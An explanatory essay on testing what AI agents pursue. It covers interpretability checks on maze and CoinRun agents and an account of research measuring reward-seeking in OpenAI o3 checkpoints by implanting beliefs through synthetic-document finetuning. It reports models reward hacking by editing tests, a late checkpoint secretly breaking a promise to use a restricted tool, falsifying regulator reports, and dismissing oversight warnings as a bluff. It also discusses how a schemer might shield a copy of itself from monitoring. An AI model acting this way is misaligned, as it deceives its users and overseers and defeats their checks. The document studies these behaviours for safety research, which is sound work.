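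The channels can reasonably be called a goal representation, since they track the cheese and patching them changes where the mouse goes. But the distinction between beliefs and motivations matters for prediction. The reader answered that editing beliefs would not reliably control a more capable agent with complicated plans, because it would be hard to work out which false belief would produce the desired behaviour. The team agreed and said they were mainly interested in how motivations are structured.

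The existing mouse only learned to reach cheese, so it is poorly suited to separating belief from desire. A better experiment would train a mouse to approach cheese when the background is black and avoid it when the background is white, then move the high activation in a cheese-tracking channel to a new location. On black, the mouse should approach the new location whether the channel encodes a belief about where the cheese is or where the mouse is trying to go. On white, it should avoid the new location if the channel encodes a belief about the cheese, and approach it if the channel encodes where the mouse is trying to go.

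Researchers could also look for an edit that changes which kind of object an agent prefers, wherever the objects are. Brown and Young's agents would suit this because their preferences among 24 objects are already known from behaviour. If an edit made an agent choose rings over crosses in every maze, while a probe of later layers could still decode which object was where, that would be much better evidence of a changed desire than sending a mouse to a different square.

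Another reader suggested testing the existing network by subtracting cheese vectors at different layers. At the input, the subtraction erases the cheese from the image. The reader expected it to keep working in layers that were still processing the image, and to stop working where the network began planning its moves. This would help locate the boundary between perception and planning, although the vector could also fail at a layer just because the activations there depend heavily on the mouse's position.

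Even if the channels encode only a belief, the mouse's attraction to the corner still needs explaining. Trim and Grayston considered whether the mouse goes to the corner as a way of getting to the cheese. They put the mouse in the top-right corner of a maze, with the cheese at the bottom left. It had less than a 10% probability of moving left, towards the cheese, and about a 51% probability of moving down. This result is evidence against that explanation, but it comes from only one maze.

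In an agent that makes explicit plans, researchers could also check whether an edit changed the plan or only the next move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a mechanistic account of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Checking that a probe reads what it seems to read

Mini and colleagues could find the cheese-tracking channels by eye because each channel is a map of the maze. In most networks, researchers need probes, as in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A probe can score highly because it has learned the task, even if the activations don't represent the answer explicitly.

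Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose checking a probe by training the same kind of probe on a control task. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The labels have no pattern, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

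| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task. But the large neural network could memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about the activations. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

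For the mouse's network, the probe's real task might be to predict whether the cheese is in the left half of the maze. For the control, a researcher could pick half of the squares at random and train another probe to predict whether the cheese is on one of them. If both probes did equally well, the first probe's success would be no evidence that the network represents left and right.

However, low selectivity wouldn't mean that the probe had learned everything by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a control task. One of its probes scored 74% on random labels, although other tests suggested that this kind of probe learned little by itself. If the maze network's activations identify the cheese's exact square, a probe could easily learn any labelling of squares, so low selectivity would partly reflect how precisely the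 network represents the cheese's position.

A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the fact being studied. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help the model when patched in. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

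A probe that predicts whether the mouse will go for the cheese needs a similar check. The mouse goes for the cheese more often when the cheese is near the corner, so the probe might detect only the cheese's distance from the corner. Shuffling the labels among mazes with the same distance would test whether the probe detects anything else.

### Checking that an edit does what its label suggests

An edit that changes the mouse's behaviour may just have disrupted the network. To check this for the cheese vector, Mini and colleagues tried adding random numbers of similar size. The mouse became somewhat incoherent, whereas it could still navigate after they subtracted the cheese vector. This rules out the idea that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect.

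But random noise is a weak control because it lacks the structure of real activations. A cheese vector from a maze with the cheese elsewhere is a fairer control because the researchers build it the same way. It had no effect, which is stronger evidence that the vector's direction matters. *SteerCheck* (2026) similarly compares steering vectors for language models with others built the same way but with randomised signs.

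The researcher should also measure whether the edited agent is still competent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that does this for language models. A judge rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are expressing the intended concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that expresses the concept but is otherwise incoherent scores zero. The equivalent for the mouse would be to count how often it reaches the new target and how often it can still reach the corner or real cheese when the edit shouldn't interfere.

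Their main result is a reason not to choose what to edit by how meaningful it looks. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features that people can often label, and found that those with more interpretable features were only slightly better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation disappeared when they selected the features that steered best. Mini and colleagues chose their channels by appearance, and channel 42, which visibly tracks the cheese, proved hard to steer with.

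*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of editing activations often produce ones unlike any the network normally has. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first value from the rightmost point of the circle and the second from the topmost point gives (1, 1), which never occurs naturally because it is 1.41 from the centre, even though each value is normal by itself.

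The same can happen when researchers patch the mouse's cheese-tracking channels. The 11 patched channels then come from one maze, and the other 117 come from a maze with different walls and perhaps a different cheese location. This might explain some of the 11% of cases in which the mouse's most likely move changed even though the cheese was in the same place.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it does not affect the later computation being studied. They call it "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally inactive, because the expected behaviour may then appear for the wrong reason. The +5.5 edit is especially suspect because the team tuned its size by hand to make it work. A simple check is to compare 5.5 with the highest values that channel 55 reaches when real cheese is present.

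*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a good example of this kind of check. The researchers patched a language model's activations to change how confident it said it was, keeping the patched activations within the natural range of sizes and directions. Patching at one position in the text restored 24.3% of the original confidence, while patching at the next position restored none. Both patches disturbed the activations about equally, so disturbance alone can't explain the effect.

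Steering also fails more often than a few successful examples suggest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studied vectors made by averaging the differences in activations between many pairs of inputs. They worked best when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and inconsistent directions were the main cause of failure. The distance between the two sets of activations seems to matter much less. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between that distance and how well steering worked.

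This fits the maze results, because a cheese vector depends on where the cheese is. Vectors from mazes with cheese in different places probably point in different directions, so their average might not work well anywhere. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted steering failures in language models into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the kind of task, the model did not seem to encode the relevant concept for that input. Failing to steer an agent in one situation therefore doesn't show that it lacks the goal in others.

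### When patching creates the effect it seems to find

Patching can also make a network use information that it normally ignores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three activations:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third copies the input to the output. If the input is 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1), and if it is 5, they are (5, 0, 5).

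Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The patch moves h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts until h₁ + h₂ is 5, as it was in the second run. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although the network never uses it that way. The output changed because the patch used information from h₁, which has no influence on the output, to move h₂, which is normally idle.

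The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, while it was working out which of two people in a sentence had received something. Patching one direction in a middle layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. But patching every activation in that part of the layer didn't reduce the preference at all. When they discarded the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. In another part of the network, which they believe the model really uses, the same check reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the average preference reverses.)

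Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can also reject correct explanations. They applied it to h₃, the activation that obviously does the copying in the tiny network. Some combinations of h₂ and h₃ cancel out and have no effect on the output, so part of the h₃ direction counts as having no influence. After they discarded that part, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly classify h₃ as an illusion.

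They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that a large change in preference matters even when the answer stays the same, since several parts of a network often contribute to one decision. They accept that in the tiny network, the distinction between real and illusory directions depends on how one chooses to describe the activations. A large drop in the check therefore doesn't settle the matter alone, but it is a reason to investigate further, for example by tracing which later parts of the network respond.

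The maze study is less exposed to this problem than studies that search for the direction with the biggest effect, because the researchers patched whole channels that they had chosen for visibly tracking the cheese. But editing channel 55 alone still changes it without changing the ten channels that normally change with it. If some of them usually counteract part of its influence, the edit will exaggerate what channel 55 does in an ordinary run. Patching the channels one at a time and then in groups, always with values from real mazes, would show how close their combined effect is to the sum of their individual effects.

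## Testing whether a language model pursues its grader's approval

Language models that companies train by reinforcement learning can also learn proxies. The model receives a task, such as a programming problem, and a grader scores its answer, often by running tests on the code. If the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model can score well either by trying to do what they want or by trying to get the grader's approval.

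*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a scoring process in training, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model that scores well isn't necessarily reward-seeking, because it could do so out of habit, without representing a grader at all.

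The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The training run aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes how the researchers asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

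Researchers could separate the mouse's two goals by moving the cheese. They can't do the same with the grader, because it isn't an object in the task. The model usually can't see the grader and has to infer what the grader rewards. If it infers that the grader rewards what the user wants, it will write the same code whether it aims to satisfy the grader or the user. To separate these goals, researchers have to change the model's beliefs about the grader.

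Reading the model's written reasoning is easier but less reliable. On evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they sometimes took such actions without mentioning the grader. Anthropic has also found signs of grader awareness in models' activations when their written reasoning contained none. Even when a model writes about the grader, it may discuss so many possibilities that nobody can tell which one led to the action.

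### Stating the conflict in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to give it new information in the prompt. A researcher can give it a coding problem and add that the grader rewards double quotation marks while users prefer single ones, then swap the two preferences and check whether the model switches quotation marks in its code.

Højmark and colleagues ran this test. When they also instructed a model to please one party above all others, the test reliably identified that party. Without such instructions, both an early and a late o3 checkpoint favoured the grader, but the late checkpoint did so no more strongly than the early one, and in many comparisons less.

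One possible reason is that a capable model may recognise an explicit conflict between users and graders as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. It was trying to please a grader, but a researcher looking only at the code it wrote would have concluded that it served users. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity and say such clear cases are rare. More often, when a model suspected a test, its reasoning was long and convoluted.

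The results also depended on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt told them to reason explicitly about each party. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 clearly favoured the grader when the conflict appeared in the developer's message, but only weakly when it appeared in the user's message.

The researchers' other main reason for distrusting this method is that it didn't show the increase in reward-seeking during training that they expected and later measured with their own method. This is weaker evidence, because a disagreement between two methods doesn't show which one is wrong. The late checkpoint was also generally less responsive to instructions in prompts, which could have reduced its measured preference for the grader.

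### Implanting opposite beliefs

Their alternative is to change the model's beliefs by finetuning it, which means training an existing model further. In synthetic document finetuning, the training material is a large set of invented documents, written as though some claim were true. The model can then absorb the claim much as it absorbed facts from its original training text, and the test prompt doesn't need to mention it. The full method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, works as follows:

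1. Choose two ways of writing code that are equally good but can't both be used at once. For example, a Python programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or step by step with a for-loop.
2. Choose two authorities, such as the grader and the community of users.
3. Describe a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another in which users prefer for-loops. A language model expands each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
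4. Finetune one copy of the model on both sets of documents. Finetune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
5. Give both copies the same ordinary coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI model following those preferences. If they did, a copy might use comprehensions just because it had read about models that did. The researchers also used almost exactly the same amount of text for each authority, about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

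The tests used three pairs of coding styles: comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control, since a coding model has little reason to care about a fictional regulation on for-loops.

An earlier version of the method, which used only one authority at a time, failed when the researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a particular authority. They expected each model to respond most strongly to documents about that authority, but it responded about as strongly to documents about the others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions. It used them because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law.

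The researchers call this belief transfer, meaning that learning what one authority wants changes the model's beliefs about what another wants. It can be sensible, since a model that serves users might assume that they want whatever the grader rewards. With documents that describe only the grader's preferences, a model that serves either the grader or users could therefore move towards comprehensions. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences is meant to stop the model from inferring what one wants from what the other wants.

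### Measuring the gap

Let f be one of the two styles, such as comprehensions, and ¬f the other. G is the grader and D the opposing authority. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the rate at which a copy uses f after learning that the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers ¬f. The gap is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second, with the preferences reversed, in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. If the rates were swapped, the gap would be −50 points, and the model would seem to follow the other authority. If the model tends to use comprehensions regardless of either authority's preference, both copies might use them in 90% of their answers, for a gap of zero.

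A problem arises when a model nearly always or nearly never uses a style, because its rate has little room to move. The researchers therefore mostly use log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

A rise from 45% to 54% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both 9 points. In log-odds the first is 0.36 and the second is 2.4, because the first multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and the second by 11. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. A style that never appears in 300 answers then gets a rate of 1/302 instead of zero.

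### Models with known preferences

The measurement would be useless if it indicated that every model pursued its grader's approval. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, each trained to please a different authority. For each version, they told the model to act for its authority in tasks where the authorities wanted different things, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own aim, and trained it on the results.

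On short Python problems, each of the three versions favoured the authority it had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap between the grader and users on comprehensions. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership sided with the leadership against the grader, so the method doesn't automatically favour the grader.

The results for the version trained to please users were less convincing. On three other sets of coding tasks, it slightly favoured the grader on average. The original gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader more on all three, so training had shifted the model towards the user. The researchers attribute the remaining preference to weak training, and report that more varied training data reduced it. This seems plausible, but it means the method is better supported for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whom a single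 model is trying to please.

A second check used models that the researchers hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the tests, a form of reward hacking.

On comprehensions, the grader's average lead over the three other authorities rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This matches Redwood's impression that its training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than a single trick. Not every reward hacker may learn something so broad, since a model could learn to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit without considering what the grader wants.

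The comparison between the two models is rough, because the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to Kimi K2.5. The effect was also less consistent for Kimi K2.5 on other tasks. On one set of tasks, it almost never wrote code that caught errors, whatever the documents had taught it, so the measurement for that style was very uncertain.

### Coding style during o3's training

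The researchers then measured four o3 checkpoints, from early to late in the training run. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three pairs of styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks, including some in which the model faced a decision such as whether to disable an oversight monitor. They scored only the style of the code, not the decision.

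On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The researchers put the probability of an increase at more than 99.9% in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If the late checkpoint had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps would probably have grown too.

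The trend was much clearer in some tasks than others, and the researchers don't know why. The gap between the grader and users almost certainly grew in short Python problems. In coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that it grew was only 17%, so it more likely shrank.

They also tested several other explanations for the average increase. The late checkpoint reasons differently from the early one, but the gap still grew when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length. It also grew when they measured it in percentage points instead of log-odds, and when they included garbled answers they had previously left out.

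Another possibility is that the late checkpoint found the documents about the grader more believable than the others. After much more reinforcement learning, it might find it natural for a grader to check quotation marks but still absurd for OpenAI's leadership to care about them. The researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents were on a scale of 1 to 20. The late one rated them slightly lower for every authority, by about 0.2 to 0.9 points, with no sign that the grader documents had become more believable relative to the others. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document may not reflect how deeply it absorbs the claim during finetuning.

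The grader has not yet been tested against another authority closely associated with programming, such as Python's official style guide. A model that has done a lot of coding might pay more attention to anything connected with code, including graders, and this comparison would help to rule that out.

### Breaking a promise to please the grader

The method used to test harmless preferences about quotation marks can also test whether a model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. The researchers wrote documents about situations in which a model could finish a task only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

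They tested the finetuned copies on a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get permission to use any restricted tools, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that one. It could keep its promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. Different goals would produce different patterns:

| What the model mainly pursues | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
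|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| The leadership's approval | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
| Honesty | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Finishing the task | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |

The late o3 checkpoint closely matched the first row, while the early one showed only a weak tendency in that direction.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
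|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, in one copy and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.1, in the other. The first is about 68 times the second, so the log-odds differed by the natural logarithm of 68, or about 4.2. For the early checkpoint, the odds differed by a factor of only about 2.1.

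Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so sampling error is roughly 5 points either way for the late gap and 7 for the early one, which is too small to explain the difference. Each rate also comes from a single finetuned copy, and another round of finetuning might give somewhat different rates. In an earlier experiment on a smaller model, the researchers repeated one coding-style finetune five times, and the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other. That range probably underestimates the variation, because the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

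In the copy with the 9% figure, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and the model kept its promise anyway. Without the 87% from the other copy, this could be mistaken for a commitment to honesty.

Before any finetuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time, so documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task made little difference. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty made a large difference. A simple explanation is that the model already expected graders to reward finished tasks, as they had throughout its training.

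In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what the grader approved of. Comparing the two copies largely cancels out any effect they share. But because of that shared effect, neither copy's rate alone measures how often the original model would break a promise.

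In one transcript, a late copy recalled that the leadership considered any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code and that an honest admission would fail them. It promised not to use the tool, used it anyway, and didn't tell the user. This example is hand-picked, but it shows a model choosing between the leadership's preference and the grader's while clearly remembering both.

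The promise task closely resembles the situations in the documents, so the model might have learned what to do in that kind of story. The researchers therefore tried another task, in which the model would face negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The grader's preference again had a large effect on the late checkpoint and a small effect on the early one. They didn't run the honesty experiment with two authorities other than the grader, so the best evidence that the growing sensitivity is specific to the grader still comes from the coding styles.

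OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, including safety training, so these results don't describe the released model. They suggest that training a model only for ability can make its honesty depend heavily on what it predicts a grader will reward.

### What the finetuned copies remember

A finetuned copy may recall a fact when asked but not use it during a task. When asked directly what each authority preferred, the o3 copies usually answered correctly. During the coding tasks, however, they sometimes mentioned the grader's preference in their written reasoning but almost never mentioned the other authority's. On some tasks, they rarely mentioned either.

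This could reintroduce belief transfer. If a copy remembers that the grader wants single quotation marks but forgets that users want double ones, it might assume that users want single ones too, and use them for the users' sake. In one published transcript, a late copy recalls the grader's preference for single quotation marks but doesn't mention the leadership's preference for double ones.

Late checkpoints also mentioned the implanted preferences more often than early ones. To check whether this explained the trend, the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled at least one preference and got none wrong. The gap in favour of the grader still grew on average. But an answer could pass this filter even if it mentioned only the grader's preference, so the check doesn't rule out belief transfer. The filter also left very little data. On each of the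 ten tasks added to the original four, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers passed. A better check would use only answers that recalled both preferences, if there were enough of them.

Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that such lapses come from the model's priorities. When they finetuned the model that served OpenAI's leadership on a conflict between the leadership and EU law, it gave the EU's preference correctly only 27% of the time, compared with every time when they used the EU documents alone. The model could evidently learn the EU's preference, but the leadership's preference interfered. On this view, thinking of graders so readily is itself part of reward-seeking. That fits the researchers' definition, but it is a weaker finding than showing that a model considers both sides and picks the grader.

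Finetuning can also change the preferences that the researcher is trying to measure. The three models trained to please a known authority chose that authority's preferred action in about 70% of test cases before finetuning and in 37% to 46% afterwards, although they still chose it about three times as often as either alternative. Tests run after finetuning could therefore understate a real preference. The researchers also didn't broadly compare the models' other behaviour before and after finetuning.

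Small differences between the documents could also favour one authority. The researchers argue that these differences can't explain changes between checkpoints, because every checkpoint read the same documents. Their argument holds only if the checkpoints react to the documents in the same way, which is why the believability ratings matter.

A small gap would be hard to interpret in a new model. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking could just mean that the model hadn't absorbed the beliefs. More capable models may also realise that someone has implanted these beliefs. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers and found only one in which a model seemed to suspect this, but the search could only detect doubts that a model wrote down.

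The measurements apply only to the kinds of task in the test. Most were short programming problems, which look a lot like the tasks that graders score in training. A model might think about graders on such problems but not in an ordinary conversation or a project lasting several days. The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of one model.

No independent replication seems to have appeared since July 2026. Apollo Research has released the documents, so others could repeat the experiments on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Repeating the o3 experiments would require OpenAI's help, because its checkpoints aren't public.

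### Reward as an end or as a means

A model could pursue reward for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else (instrumental reward-seeking). For example, a model with a long-term aim might try to score well so that its developers don't retrain it and remove that aim. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish the two, since both kinds of model change their behaviour when they learn that the grader rewards something different.

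The difference matters when pleasing the grader no longer serves the model's other aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers a model assigned to monitor another copy of itself. If it wants only its own reward, it will probably report the copy's misbehaviour, because developers might reward it for doing so and it gains nothing by staying silent. If it wants to keep its influence over what AI systems do, it might stay silent, since a report could lead developers to withdraw both copies. A schemer, which seeks influence to achieve some further goal, could have a similar reason to protect its copy.

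The mouse that collected keys needed them to open chests. Researchers could find out whether it also wanted keys for their own sake by giving it more than it could use. The equivalent test for a language model is to offer it reward that would reduce its future influence. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully give a model control over its own training in an isolated system. A model that wants reward for its own sake should set its reward to the maximum, even if this reveals a problem and stops its release, whereas a model that wants influence should behave well.

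The model has to believe the offer, but it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. If they do train models on the results of such tests, later models may learn to distrust the tests, and the developers could end up with a model that still seeks reward but hides it better.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* led to a dispute about whether a much simpler experiment could serve the same purpose. The model must produce a number, and the prompt contains a hint that going against the user's instructions by giving an odd number will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It followed hints offering a "reward", and increasingly a "score" or "grade", but not hints offering something undesirable, such as a "cost". This suggests that it wasn't just following any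 conspicuous hint.

The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that a human would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. It sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff, because nobody could review so much data. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being extremely hard to read, after decoding the hint by reasoning alone.

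One commenter on the post argued that only a model close to a terminal reward-seeker would behave like this. A schemer would have much to lose by cheating so openly, since developers could train the behaviour away. On this view, the late checkpoint's behaviour in this environment reflected its actual goals.

One of the environment's creators disagreed, for several reasons. The checkpoint had been trained only for ability, so it had little reason to hide misbehaviour. It often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers wanted it to follow the hint. It might also have judged, perhaps correctly, that a trick with odd numbers would never lead to expensive retraining. And a model that had originally sought reward for some further purpose could have learned to pursue reward directly, without thinking about that purpose each time.

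I think the objection succeeds, because following the hint separates the two motives only if the model believes that doing so would have bad consequences for it later. The experiment didn't show that the model believed this. The method that changed o3's beliefs about graders could perhaps create this belief, using documents that describe developers retraining or withdrawing any model that follows such hints. A model that wanted reward only as a means would then have a reason to stop following them, although a terminal reward-seeker might also stop if it expected to lose reward immediately.

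The two also disagreed about why the released o3 followed the hint less often. The reader suggested that OpenAI's later training had mostly removed the tendency for the right reasons. The creator replied that when o3 resists the hint, it often reasons at length about being in an alignment test, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

The creator doubted that this checkpoint was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. The same uncertainty would be more serious in a model that could handle such tasks. The creator recommended developing safeguards that work even when researchers can't tell which kind of reward-seeker they have.

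## Weighing behavioural and internal evidence that disagree

Studies of an agent's behaviour and of its network's internals can point to different goals. Sometimes one study is wrong, but often both are right and measure different things. Value estimates, probes and written reasoning all provide evidence about an agent, but they need not match what determines its next action.

### When parts of one agent differ

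Langosco and colleagues found a conflict of this kind inside their CoinRun agents. They trained the agents with an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses the moves and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. After training, the actor plays without using the critic.

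The critic's estimate may not show what the agent is pursuing. The researchers measured it on 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than at earlier stages, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they calculated which parts of the image influenced the estimate, the wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin.

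The critic had apparently learned to expect reward at the wall, but the actor was not heading for the wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which puts the true rate at 97% or higher, at 95% confidence. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, so an agent pursuing high critic estimates would have stopped there or come back.

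The two parts also seem to differ about the coin, which attracted the actor slightly but left the critic's estimate unchanged.

The actor's behaviour is the better guide to what the agent will do, because the critic has no influence on the moves once training ends. The critic would matter again if training resumed, or if someone built a planner that used its value estimates to choose moves. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor's moves could still conflict with the critic's estimates even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

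An agent that runs through a permeable wall could be pursuing either "move right" or "follow the course to its end". A good next test would use mirrored levels, with the start on the right and the end wall on the left, so that the two goals require opposite moves.

### When mistakes fit the agent's beliefs

An agent that moves badly may have no goal, or it may have a goal and a false belief about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to tell these apart in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model received a grid as text, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. In the most maze-like grids, 67% of its moves were optimal. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference, so a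 general preference for one direction can't explain the mistakes.

A useless key also affected the model. With no door in the way, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it collected a key lying on one of them in 67% of runs. These results are weaker evidence that the model was pursuing keys than they seem. Only about 3% of moves in the first test were suboptimal, and even random moves would often lead towards the key. The instructions also explained at length how keys open doors, even when the grid had no door.

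The researchers trained a probe to recover the model's internal map of the grid from its activations just before it began to reason. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, the probe predicted what was on that square. A probe with 1,024 hidden units was right about 70% of the time. Its best accuracy was 75.7%, on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. The larger probe located walls poorly and marked several squares around the true positions of the agent and the goal, but its best guesses for those positions were less than two steps off on average. Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe of about this size can memorise random labels, so a control task would help show how much of the map came from the model.

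The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They concluded that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, could explain a substantial share of the failures.

Whether 57.9% is impressive depends on how often a wrong move would suit the decoded map by chance, and the study gives no such baseline. It does give the inverse rate, which is the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the real grid. This was 86.6% in the smallest grids and 61.1% in the largest. Together with the other published rates, it implies roughly these counts:

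| Out of 1,000 moves | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 888 | 657 |
| Right only on the real grid | 85 | 130 |
| Right only on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |
| Wrong on both | 14 | 85 |

If the model were acting on the probe's decoded map, its moves should match that map wherever the map and the real grid disagree. In small grids, the moves match the real grid more often, by 85 to 13, and in the largest grids they match each equally often. The real grid also predicts the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map does in every grid size. The model must therefore be using information about the grid that the probe misses.

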